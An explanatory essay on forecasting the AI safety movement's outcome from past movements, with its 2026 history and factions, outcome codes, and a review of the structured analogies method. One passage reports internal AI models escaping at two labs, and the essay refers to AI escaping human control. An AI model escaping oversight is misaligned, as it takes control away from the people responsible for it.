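# Forecasting the future of the AI safety movement from past movements

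## The AI safety movement and the forecasting question

The AI safety movement consists of the researchers, organisations, campaigners and supporters who want action against severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence. These risks include AI systems escaping human control and, in the worst case, human extinction. Members of the movement disagree about much else, including whether to work for the companies that build the most capable systems or protest against them.

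The AI safety movement was small and little known for most of its history. In the autumn of 2026 it became a subject of national politics in the United States, and people began to ask what would come of it. Public concern about AI risk might produce lasting policy, fade, or split into hostile camps. It is too early to know which will happen, but historians can already describe the outcomes of earlier campaigns over dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons and genetically modified crops. A forecaster can compare the new movement with those campaigns.

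### From research field to public campaign

The early AI safety movement deliberately avoided publicity. Its members feared that public warnings about machines more intelligent than people would tempt someone to build them, and they were partly right. *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller, spread the idea that AI could cause human extinction and also helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Much of the field's early money and talent came from effective altruism, a movement that uses quantitative reasoning to try to do the most good. Advocates took jobs in AI laboratories, government offices and think tanks, and tried to persuade the people they worked with.

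The first large public appeals came in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. PauseAI, a protest group that began in the Netherlands, held its first demonstrations that spring.

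The policy gains of that year still came from insider advocacy. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met prominent safety advocates several times. In *no more neutral experts*, Anton Leicht, a policy writer who opposes building a mass movement, credits those meetings with both Britain's AI Safety Institute and the international summit at Bletchley Park. He thinks this method no longer works in the major AI countries, because politicians now know about AI and don't get their first impression of it from safety experts. Some of the gains also didn't last. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* points to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the Trump administration rescinded.

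Street protests stayed tiny. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, attributed this to temperament, saying that people who understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". In 2025 a handful of activists went on hunger strike, including Michaël Trazzi, who fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices. Trazzi then organised a protest called Stop the AI Race, which drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's San Francisco offices in March 2026. The following month someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted in PauseAI's public chat server, and PauseAI condemned the attack.

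The movement's list of allies grew faster than its crowds. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement of shared principles from March, has endorsers as different as the AFL-CIO's technology institute, Progressive Democrats of America and the Congress of Christian Leaders. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), a Future of Life Institute press release, presents them as an "emerging pro-human movement". In July Public First Action, an advocacy group with money from Anthropic, announced a $15 million project to win over conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). In August climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions launched Irreplaceable, a non-profit that aims to turn anxiety about AI into federal legislation.

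### September to November 2026

The 4 August issue of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* led with the escape of internal models at both OpenAI and Anthropic. On 9 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, announced in a viral post that he had resigned from Anthropic because AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recorded a surge in attention to AI risk over the following days.

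The episode was unusual in how many people inside the companies agreed with him. Irreplaceable's campaign page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, quotes some of them, though it dates Coxon's post a day earlier. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that AI "might kill everyone and we need to slow down". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of improvement. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) describes his plan, under which outside evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops inside the leading laboratories, and the United States and its allies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, including China's. Altman also supported pacing development. Other technology leaders objected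 to the suggestion that they could not keep their own products safe.

Suspicion also came from the left. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic might want a slowdown because they were quickly spending their investors' money. By late September, many accounts on X were accusing people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups amplified those accusations, but concedes that well-funded groups also promote the warnings.

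Little of the attention led to street protest. On 17 September, about a week after Coxon's post, roughly two dozen people attended a Stop the AI Race rally outside a large software conference in San Francisco, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026).

In October, groups on the left and right put organised pressure on candidates. On the left, Guardrails Action warned politicians that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulation, as Gold (2026) reported on 7 October in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*. The same morning, Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, described a super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) targeting candidates of both parties in competitive districts. On the right, Humans First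 published an "America First AI Policy" platform, which Gold (2026) covered in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*. Conservatives lead Humans First, but in the spring it also had a "Head of Left Coalition", Alex McCoy.

The Freeze AI walkout followed on 20 October. Irreplaceable organised it and listed 18 partner organisations on its page, later 22. Most came from other causes, including the Sunrise Movement (climate), National Nurses United (labour), the Women's March, and Food & Water Watch. Participants demanded a freeze on AI development until the public and Congress could set rules. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports that the walkout took place in 50 cities and college campuses, with about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. If every site had drawn that many, the national total would have been around 1,200. This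 is only a rough estimate, since turnout may well have been different in New York or Los Angeles, but it suggests that the network of organisations had not yet attracted many protesters.

Candidates who favoured AI regulation did well in the midterm elections of 3 November. The movement's best-known quarrel became public on 18 November, when CAIS led more than 1,000 signatories in the MisAnthropic Statement, which attacks Anthropic for racing to build the same self-improving AI that the company warns could escape human control. The next day Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

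### Factions and their demands

*The AI safety debate is confusing*, McQue's (2026) guide for NPR, describes a wider range of competing voices than safety advocates and industry, and Gage (2026) counts six factions in *The AI factions*. Gage, who directs the Higher Ground Institute, covers AI politics as a whole, so her list includes the movement's main opponents, the Tech Right.

| Faction | What its members want | How they act |
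| --- | --- | --- |
| Tech Right | Fast development, and one federal law that overrides the states | Super PACs with money from venture capitalists and OpenAI's president |
| AI Safety | Binding rules for the leading laboratories now, with both parties behind them | Super PACs for candidates of both parties; Anthropic gave $40 million to an allied non-profit |
| AI Populists | Less power for the people who control AI; Democrats as the party that stands up to them | Campaigns against candidates with AI-industry backing |
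| MAGA Populists | Limits on data centres and on Big Tech | Votes, above all in local fights over data centres |
| AI Ethics | Action on present harms, such as bias and surveillance | Research and public argument, with no election spending |
| Pragmatists | Workable legislation | Work on the text of bills |

Gage's "AI Safety" row is narrower than the AI safety movement. Irreplaceable's campaigners talk like populists about jobs, privacy and billionaires, but extinction is also central to their appeal. Anyone who walked out on 20 October over that risk is part of the movement too.

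The deepest dispute is over what a careful AI company should do. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a choice between persuading developers to stop advancing their systems and making sure that the most responsible developers stay in the lead. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) sets out the reasoning behind the second option. Its "Plan A" is a global pause on AI development, hopefully for decades. Under "Plan C", if no such pause happens, the companies that take the danger seriously stop together for as long as their lead over less careful rivals lasts, perhaps two months or six, and spend that time making their most advanced systems safe before releasing them.

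Scott Alexander, a blogger with a long history in the movement, prefers Plan A and wants Plan C as a backup. Many of his opponents also prefer a pause, but they disagree with him about what a careful company should do while there isn't one. Plan C requires the company to keep racing, because its lead over its rivals is all the time it will have. Alexander's opponents hold that the company must stop now, whatever its rivals do, and that its safety-minded staff should quit. He calls their position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". In October, Bengio, a pioneer of the technology, appealed to staff directly in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

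How much Plan C can achieve depends largely on how long the lead is. In the LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) estimates that Anthropic will have less than a month of lead it can use. If so, Plan C would achieve very little. CA23 nonetheless grants that it is one of the few plans anyone has fully worked out, and that commercial success gives Anthropic influence over policy.

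The accounts of this dispute come from people with a stake in it. CAIS publishes Hiscott and Hendrycks's newsletter and led the MisAnthropic Statement, while Anthropic, the statement's target, is the largest funder that Gage names for the AI Safety faction's election work. The breadth of the statement's support is also easy to overrate. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, noted that the signatories range from Nobel laureates to Beff Jezos, the pseudonymous champion of accelerating AI. People that far apart can agree that Anthropic should not call itself safe, but they are unlikely to agree on a law.

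Advocates also disagree about party politics. The Public First network, the AI Safety faction's main vehicle, backs both Republicans and Democrats because it wants the issue to be bipartisan. The AI Populists want it to be a Democratic issue, and each Republican they defeat over AI gives that party less reason to support it. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the pressure to deliver results to split the Democrats themselves. The nationalist platform of Humans First adds another strain, because export controls and visa restrictions fit poorly with a global pause that China would have to accept.

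Another open question is whom the movement should let in. Leicht fears that a popular movement would replace its focus on extinction risk with causes that attract more people, such as stopping data centres. McCoy answers that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that organised constituencies will shape the result. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, observes that the climate movement survives its many quarrels because everyone in it wants less warming. AI campaigners do not yet have a shared goal of this kind.

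On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter to the Senate (ARI, 2026) whose signatories asked for mandatory safety standards set by government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for the states to go further than federal law. They included the Future of Life Institute, CAIS's political arm, Consumer Reports and the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies. Public Citizen and Humans in Control also signed, then joined the walkout a month later, so at least some organisations see no conflict between asking for a freeze and accepting a law that stops short of one.

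### The question, and the pull of precedent

The events of the autumn can support a forecast that this concern will become lasting policy, that it will fade, or that it will split. A wide coalition has agreed on a short list of laws, which points to lasting policy. A rally in the week of greatest attention drew two dozen people, which points to fading. The fight over Anthropic and the contest over which party owns the issue point to a split.

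People use past movements to forecast this one because they have little else to go on. The mass campaign is a few months old, and polls can measure today's worry but not whether it will last ten years. Older campaigns have ended, so forecasters can see how they turned out. Many organisers also learned their trade in older campaigns. Climate activists helped to found Irreplaceable, and Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, started out in environmental policy. Precedent is useful for recruiting as well. Irreplaceable's page cites the nuclear freeze rally of 1982 as a model and notes that experts called the demand for a freeze naive.

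One problem with forecasting from past movements is that there are many of them, and the forecaster chooses which to use. The writer Erik Hoel, who in 2023 wanted AI campaigners to use "panic, lobbying, and outrage", took climate activism as his model. De Simone draws a warning about political polarisation from the same movement. Trazzi, the hunger striker, cites Gandhi. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, which he says changed the public's mind very quickly. In each case the lesson matches what the speaker was already doing or urging. Forecasters also decide which resemblances count and which end point to use. Abolition looks fast if they measure the shift in opinion. But it took two decades from the founding of the campaign's committee in 1787 to the ban on the slave trade, and about three more to end slavery itself, so a pessimist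 could use the same campaign, with the same dates, to support the opposite forecast.

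## What counts as durable policy, fading or splitting

The campaign against slavery can support opposite forecasts because people choose its end point after they know what happened. Forecasters can prevent this by writing down beforehand what each outcome means, when they will check for it and what evidence they will use to decide. The definitions are good enough if two people working separately give the same case the same label.

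Coders give each movement an outcome code of durable policy, fading or splitting at the horizon, ten years after the movement's peak. Finding the peak requires a measure of attention. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, track American concern about crime with three measures: press coverage, congressional hearings, and the share of people who tell Gallup that crime is the country's most important problem. All three rose together in the late 1960s. A coder can choose the year when at least two of these measures are at their highest, or the year when press coverage is highest if all three peak in different years.

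| Code | Test at the horizon | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Durable policy | Binding rules that answer the movement's main demand are in force and still restrain most of what they were meant to restrain | Statutes and regulations; inspections, refused licences and fines; the regulator's staff and budget |
| Splitting | No such rules, and either the movement's main organisations campaign against each other's laws or policy changes with the party in power | Organisations' positions on named bills; party platforms, roll-call votes, repeals after elections |
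| Fading | No such rules, and both attention and mobilisation are below half their peak level | Press coverage, polls and hearings; turnout, membership and income of campaign groups |

A movement's main demand is the minimum its mainstream supporters asked for at the movement's peak, not its most ambitious slogan. For AI safety, that is closer to the mandatory standards and independent audits in September's letter to the Senate than to a global pause. Voluntary pledges and advisory bodies do not count as binding rules. The threshold of one half in the test for fading is arbitrary, and a third might work just as well, but coders must choose the threshold before they see the data.

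Every movement has internal disputes, so the test for splitting has to be strict. The AI safety movement would meet it if groups that want a freeze began to lobby against an audit bill because it lets development continue. The difference between a freeze and an audit law doesn't amount to a split as long as groups such as Public Citizen support both. The dispute over whether a careful AI company should keep racing doesn't meet the test either, because many people on both sides would welcome a pause.

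A gap between the parties in polls is limited evidence of splitting, because voters can disagree for years while the law stays the same. *A Cooling Climate for Change* (Guber, 2013), for example, uses Gallup surveys from 1990, 2000 and 2010 to study the partisan divide over global warming. Coders should look for a change of policy after a change of government, such as the Trump administration's cancellation of President Biden's executive order on AI.

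### The issue-attention cycle

The best-known account of how public concern fades comes from the economist Anthony Downs. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that American attention to most domestic problems goes through five stages, almost always in the same order:

1. In the pre-problem stage, some experts or interest groups are alarmed but the public is not. Conditions are usually worse at this point than they will be when people start to care.
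2. Alarmed discovery follows, often after dramatic events. It comes with "euphoric enthusiasm" about society's ability to solve the problem quickly.
3. People gradually realise what a solution would cost. Money is only part of it, because the problem often comes from arrangements that benefit millions. Cars cause smog and congestion, but their owners want to keep driving.
4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid the thought, and some get bored. By then another issue has usually reached its own second stage.
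5. In the post-problem stage the issue gets little attention, with occasional revivals.

Downs didn't expect every problem to follow this course. Those that do generally have three features: most people don't suffer from the problem, the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it isn't exciting or has stopped being so. AI risk has the second feature, but it has the first only in an odd sense, since extinction would affect everyone but nobody suffers from it yet.

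The fifth stage of the cycle includes a claim about durable policy, although people often cite the cycle as a theory of fading. The institutions and programmes that governments set up during the excitement "almost always persist", and often have some effect after the public has moved on. The article's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran much of President Johnson's War on Poverty. The example proved shaky, because President Nixon tried to dismantle the office the year after the article appeared and President Reagan abolished it in 1981, although most of its programmes continued inside another department.

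Peters and Hogwood tested the theory in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), using 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In five areas where they could compare the periods before and after the peak decade, activity was on average 66% higher afterwards, which supports the claim about persistence.

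The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. They could not make the comparison for the environment, the subject of the original article, because it peaked in the 1970s, at the end of their data. Their final "decade" also lasts twelve and a half years. Adjusted for period length, changes in transport, one of the five areas, fell from about 22 per ten years before its peak to about 18 afterwards, while changes in welfare still rose from about 10 to 20.

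Their most useful idea for coding is the difference between termination, when a government abolishes an organisation and puts nothing in its place, and succession, when a new body takes over similar work. The end of the Office of Economic Opportunity was largely a succession, but a coder who checked only whether an organisation with that name still existed would have recorded a termination.

### Why some rules last

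Baumgartner and colleagues give a reason to expect rules to outlast attention. Governments, like people, can concentrate on only a few issues at a time, so they leave most policy to small communities of specialists, who change it slowly. Occasionally a new way of seeing an issue draws in outsiders. Politicians, journalists and the public then react to one another, and policy can change greatly in a short time. This pattern of long stability broken by sudden change is called punctuated equilibrium. For example, Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The issue then went back to the specialists, but such bursts leave behind new institutions that often shape policy for years.

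Those institutions don't necessarily favour the people who are worried. *Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney, 2011) describes how enthusiasm for nuclear power in the 1940s led American officials to support the industry and defer to its experts. By the time the public turned against nuclear power, the policy was hard to reverse.

The political scientist Eric Patashnik is less confident that a burst of reform will last. His main example in *Reforms at Risk* (2008) is the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which closed dozens of tax breaks and lowered rates for millions of people. Both parties applauded when President Reagan signed it. Congress never repealed the act, but the coalition behind it fell apart and politicians of both parties brought special tax breaks back. Airline deregulation, by contrast, survived. *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (Patashnik and Zelizer, 2013) explains the difference partly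 by the fact that Congress abolished the board that had protected airlines from competition but kept the old procedures for writing tax bills. A reform is more likely to last if it breaks up the arrangement it replaces and gives new groups a reason to defend it. *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability* (Patashnik and Weaver, 2020) urges analysts to consider whether a law will build that kind of support before it passes.

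The two accounts disagree about what a law needs to last once public attention fades. According to the first, new institutions tend to last by default, while according to the second, someone with power has to want them. The tax case is strong evidence that new institutions do not always last by default, and Baumgartner and colleagues say their theory cannot predict the fate of a particular issue. The second account therefore gives a forecaster more to check when studying a single movement.

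Outright repeal is fairly rare, at least for spending programmes. Patashnik and Zelizer cite an estimate by Berry, Burden and Howell that such a programme has a 1% chance of ending in each of its first ten years, which gives it about a 90% chance of surviving all ten (0.99^10). The risk of repeal rises when the Congress that inherits a programme differs in party make-up from the one that created it. I would assume a lower survival rate for AI law, because safety regulation doesn't have recipients who expect payments. The estimate still suggests that coders should spend more time looking for erosion than for repeal.

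### Cases that fit two codes

Cases often meet more than one description, so coders should test for durable policy first, then splitting, then fading.

Under this order, a movement that disappears while its rules survive counts as durable policy. For example, in January 1996 only 12% of Americans named air and water pollution among their greatest concerns, according to Resources' *Public Opinion on the Environment*, but the main federal pollution laws of the 1970s were still in force. The code describes what became of the concern, and campaigners may well disband because they have won.

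Rules that survive on paper are harder to classify. Jordan and Moore (2020), in *Quest for Durability*, call a policy durable only if it lasts a long time and keeps its influence, so a rule that no longer has any effect doesn't qualify. Their 2023 paper, *The durability–flexibility dialectic*, still found the literature unclear about what durability means. A workable test is that the policy's central duty must still cover most of the activity it was written for, and the regulator must have used its powers in the last three years. Coders should also check for two less visible ways to undo a policy that Patashnik and Zelizer list alongside repeal: cutting off a programme's money and passing a later law that makes it irrelevant. If the policy fails the test, the case moves on to the tests for splitting and fading, even if officials relaxed the policy for a good reason, such as evidence that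 the danger was smaller than people feared. Coders should record that reason in the case notes.

The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, is a good practice case for this classification. It passed on a party-line vote in 2010. In an interview for the Watson Institute's *Healthy change* (2016), Patashnik expected it to escape outright repeal but thought it vulnerable to erosion. In 2017 Congress tried and failed to repeal it, then cut the penalty for going without insurance to zero. The subsidies and most of the insurance rules were still operating in 2020, so the law counts as durable policy despite a decade of partisan conflict.

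If a law is no longer in force at the horizon, the coder should ask who removed it. The case is a split if the other party removed it after taking office and the parties still disagree at the horizon. The coder should instead apply the test for fading to cases like the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988, which Congress passed overwhelmingly and repealed by large margins about a year later, after a backlash among the elderly people it was supposed to help. The same test applies to a movement whose camps fought each other early on but had all gone quiet by year ten.

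A success that both parties supported can also turn partisan decades later, as environmental policy did in the United States. Such a case keeps its ten-year code, and a coder who wants to assess year thirty adds a second code for that date.

### Outcome, truth and influence

The codes don't measure whether a movement was right. If Downs is correct, attention to a problem follows its own course and is a poor guide to how bad the problem is, so a true warning can fade. Mistaken warnings can also produce rules that last for generations. Successful prevention is especially hard to judge, because the outcome looks the same whether the rules averted a disaster or none was coming.

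The codes also don't show whether the movement caused the result. An accident, a court or a company that wants to burden its rivals can produce the law that campaigners asked for. Peters and Hogwood found that federal reorganisation peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of twelve policy areas, and in the following decade in four others. That would fit a government responding to the public, but timing by decade can't show whether public concern caused the reorganisation. Historians still argue about how much the nuclear freeze campaign contributed to later arms cuts. Coders can usually agree on whether a rule exists long before anyone settles such an argument.

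### A question that can be scored

The forecaster takes September 2026 as the AI safety movement's peak and estimates the probabilities that its outcome on 30 September 2036 will be durable policy, splitting or fading. Estimates for the United States and the European Union are separate, and the three probabilities for each add up to 100%.

| Outcome | United States | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
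| Durable policy | Federal law obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks; an outside body checks them; an agency has used its enforcement powers since September 2033 | EU law imposes the same duty and outside checks; the Commission has used its enforcement powers since September 2033 |
| Splitting | The first test fails, and either a new administration or Congress of the other party reversed such a rule and the parties still disagree, or at least three movement organisations on each side are fighting over the same bill | The first test fails, and either a new Parliament or Commission reversed the duty and the largest party groups still disagree, or movement organisations are divided in the same way |
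| Fading | Both tests above fail; press coverage, hearings and campaign groups' income are all below half their level in the year from September 2026 | Both tests above fail; press coverage, parliamentary questions and campaign groups' income are all below half that level |
| Where to look | US Code, Federal Register, agency enforcement records, congressional votes, non-profit tax returns | Official Journal, Commission decisions, Parliament's roll-call votes, EU Transparency Register |

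The movement organisations in the American column are the signatories of September's letter to the Senate and the partners in October's walkout. If a movement stays large and united for ten years but still has no law, none of the codes fits and the question is void. The probabilities are therefore conditional on one of the three outcomes happening.

A standard way to grade a forecast is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between each outcome's probability and what happened, counting the actual outcome as 1 and the others as 0. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2. Someone who gives each of the three outcomes a probability of one third scores 0.67 whatever happens, so a forecast based on past movements has to score lower than that to be useful.

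The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, with duties for the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, so the European question is largely whether such duties survive and have force. In the United States, Congress would first have to pass them. The American test also excludes state law, although a strict Californian statute could bind most of the leading laboratories. Anyone who expects regulation to come from the states would need a separate question about them.

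The weakest part of the question is the peak, because nobody can yet know when attention to AI safety will be highest, whereas coders of past movements can look back and see. If concern about AI peaks in 2030, a check in September 2036 will come only about six years later, giving attention less time to fall and any new law less time to erode than in the older cases. The date should still stay fixed, because a forecaster who is allowed to move the peak later can also change the answer.

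## The structured analogies procedure and the evidence for it

Fixing the question in advance stops forecasters from choosing a convenient end point, but they can still choose a convenient precedent. Green and Armstrong (2004) suspected that people who forecast from analogies usually stop looking once they find one that supports the forecast they already have. Their paper, *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, proposed a procedure that makes this harder.

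One of their examples is an oil refinery planned for Eastport, Maine. Officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency approved it after comparing the site only with Milford Haven in Wales, which they considered the closest match. Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 the supertanker Sea Empress ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

In structured analogies, experts supply past cases and judge how similar each is to the target, and an administrator uses a fixed rule to turn those judgements into a forecast. The reasoning is that experts know a lot about past cases but aren't reliable at combining many pieces of information.

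### The five steps

1. The administrator writes a short, accurate description of the target, with advice from experts who are unbiased or whose biases oppose each other. If possible, the description includes a list of outcomes the target could have.
2. The administrator recruits people who are likely to know of similar situations. Green and Armstrong suggested at least five. Their later review, Armstrong and Green, in *Forecasting Methods and Principles*, recommends about ten.
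3. Each expert describes as many analogues as possible, without considering yet how similar they are.
4. Each expert lists the similarities and differences between each analogue and the target, gives the analogue a similarity rating from 0 to 10, and picks the outcome on the administrator's list that is closest to what happened in the analogue.
5. The administrator applies a combining rule chosen beforehand.

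Green and Armstrong used one of many reasonable rules for turning an expert's analogues into a forecast. They took the outcome of the expert's highest-rated analogue, and broke ties in favour of the outcome with the most support from the expert's other analogues. In the current version of the procedure, the administrator applies this rule to each expert's analogues and forecasts the most common outcome.

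A completed questionnaire from their experiment shows how this works. The target was a disguised corporate takeover. "Expander", a telecommunications company, had turned down an offer to buy only the mobile business of "Localville", and made a hostile bid for the whole company. The experts could choose between four outcomes: the bid fails completely (A), Expander buys only the mobile business (B), the bid succeeds at or near the offer price of $43 a share (C), or it succeeds at a much higher price (D). One expert listed three analogues:

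| Analogue | Comparison with the target | Similarity rating | Closest outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A bank takeover | Same issue, different industry | 8 | C |
| A merger of government agencies | Also a takeover, but the government ordered it | 4 | D |
| A merger of two facilities | Also combined similar operations | 3 | B |

The bank takeover has the highest rating, so the forecast is C, and the other two analogues have no effect on it. An administrator could instead use the ratings as weights. They add up to 15, so C would get 8/15, or 53%, D would get 27% and B 20%. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, describes this kind of similarity-weighted average as the usual way to summarise the experts' lists. Weighting produces probabilities, but it gives A no chance because this expert didn't recall a bid that failed.

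The two rules agree in this example but can disagree. If the expert had rated the two mergers 5 and 4 and matched both to D, D would have totalled 9 against 8 for C, but the highest-rated analogue would still have matched C.

This expert had more than 20 years of experience in conflict management, spent an hour on the task, and saw almost no chance that more time would change the forecast. Such confidence was a poor guide in this conflict, since only one of the 12 structured forecasts was correct.

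### The test on eight conflicts

Green and Armstrong found very little earlier evidence on whether analogies improve forecasts, and nobody had tested the full procedure. In one study, by Buehler, Griffin and Ross, people who thought of similar past situations made less optimistic estimates of how long a computer assignment would take them. In another, on sales promotions, a structured use of past cases did no better than an experienced buyer.

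They therefore wrote descriptions of eight real conflicts, each no more than two pages long and with three to six possible outcomes. They recruited experts through mailing lists for specialists in conflict or forecasting. They disguised conflicts that had already ended if they thought it necessary, and excluded eight responses from experts who recognised the case. Some experts forecast however they liked (unaided judgement), while others followed the structured analogies procedure. Five people who knew what had happened then rated how well each possible outcome matched it. A forecast counted as correct if it was the outcome with the highest median rating.

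| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement, % correct (forecasts) | Structured analogies, % correct (forecasts) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telecom takeover | 25 | 0 (8) | 8 (12) |
| Artists occupy a gallery to demand state support | 17 | 10 (20) | 27 (11) |
| Athletes demand 55% of revenue | 25 | 18 (11) | 57 (14) |
| Employee disputes a downgraded job | 25 | 31 (13) | 36 (14) |
| Manufacturer considers new plants under political pressure | 33 | 36 (14) | 38 (8) |
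| Supermarket chain considers a new sales arrangement | 33 | 38 (17) | 50 (12) |
| Two countries dispute a dam | 33 | 50 (8) | 92 (12) |
| Nurses threaten more strikes over pay | 33 | 73 (15) | 57 (14) |
| Average of the eight conflicts | 28 | 32 (106) | 46 (97) |

Structured forecasts did better in seven of the eight conflicts. *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007), the journal version of the paper, reported the same averages. A one-tailed test gave a p-value of 0.04, meaning that a difference at least this large in favour of the procedure would occur about 4% of the time if the procedure had no effect.

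The nurses' dispute was the exception. All three experts who couldn't think of an analogue got the outcome right, compared with six of the ten who listed one analogue and two of the four who listed more. Perhaps the outcome was easy to guess from the description and analogues only distracted people, but the samples are too small to tell.

The average also depends heavily on two conflicts, the athletes' dispute and the dam dispute, which account for about three-quarters of the total gain. Without them, the structured forecasts would have been right 36% of the time and the unaided ones 31%, a difference too small to matter much in practice.

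### Several analogues, experience and collaboration

Nearly all of the procedure's gain in accuracy came from experts who listed two or more analogues. They were right 56% of the time, compared with 38% for experts who listed one and 34% for those who tried to use the procedure but couldn't think of any.

Green and Armstrong's rule used only the expert's highest-rated analogue, so the others affected the forecast only in a tie. A longer list may have helped by giving the expert more candidates for the top place. It may also just be a sign that the expert knew the subject well, in which case asking other experts for more analogues would do little to improve their forecasts.

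Personal knowledge of the analogue seemed to help too. Forecasts were right 49% of the time when the highest-rated case came from the expert's own life or that of someone close, and 37% when it came from third-party accounts. When experts had both several analogues and direct experience of the closest one, 60% of their forecasts were correct, compared with 39% of the rest. However, the 60% figure comes from only 23 forecasts, about three per conflict.

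General expertise didn't help. Experts with at least five years in conflict management did slightly worse than those with less, and people who rated their experience with similar conflicts highly did clearly worse than those who rated it low. A companion study of unaided forecasts also found little benefit from expertise. Undergraduates were right 29% of the time and experts 32%, according to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*.

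Collaboration did not improve accuracy either. Experts who discussed the problem with others were right 42% of the time, compared with 44% for those who worked alone, even though the collaborators were more experienced and took 45 minutes rather than 30. Green and Armstrong recommended that experts work alone to save time.

### How much depends on the combining rule

After listing and rating their analogues, the experts made their own forecasts. These were right 42% of the time, so working through the analogues seems to have helped even without a rule. In 22 cases, though, the experts' forecasts differed from what their analogues implied. The experts were right in 25% of those cases, while the rule would have been right in 45%.

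Green and Armstrong then tried four other rules on all 210 analogues that had ratings and outcomes:

| Combining rule | % correct |
| --- | --- |
| Outcome of the highest-rated analogue | 46 |
| Outcome with the most analogues | 40 |
| Outcome with the highest total similarity rating | 39 |
| Analogues divided among outcomes in proportion to total ratings | 40 |
| Analogues divided among outcomes in proportion to average ratings | 39 |

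With any of the other four rules, the advantage over unaided judgement roughly halves, from 14 percentage points to seven or eight. Green and Armstrong chose their rule before the test, so they didn't select it for its results. But it beat the next best rule by only six percentage points, or about six forecasts out of 97, and the order could easily change with a different set of eight conflicts. A forecast for the AI safety movement should therefore report the results under both the highest-rated analogue and a weighted rule. If the two disagree, this experiment gives only weak grounds for choosing between them.

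### What the experiment leaves open

The experts chose whether to take part, and Green and Armstrong did not assign them to methods at random. They also moved the 44 forecasts from people who couldn't think of an analogue into the unaided group. This left the structured group with people who knew of relevant cases, who might have been better forecasters anyway. In practice, some experts asked to use the procedure won't be able to think of an analogue. If the 44 forecasts are counted as attempts at the procedure, roughly 42% of its forecasts were correct, compared with 31% for experts who weren't asked to use analogies. That is still a useful improvement, but the recount doesn't remove the self-selection.

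The task was easier than most real forecasting because experts chose from a short list of outcomes that included a reasonable description of what happened. Experts also decided for themselves which outcome each analogue matched, and no one checked the facts. Written tests for each outcome code should make that step more reliable.

A bigger worry is that none of the eight conflicts was a slow movement. Each ended with a decision or settlement between a few identifiable parties, whereas a movement's outcome depends on many decisions by people who may not be involved yet. The outcome options also didn't specify timing, while the forecast for AI safety is about where things stand on a particular date. The artists' occupation is probably the closest case to a protest movement, and three of its 11 structured forecasts were right. Green and Armstrong later applied the procedure to alarm over global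 warming, but they were making a forecast, not testing the procedure's accuracy again.

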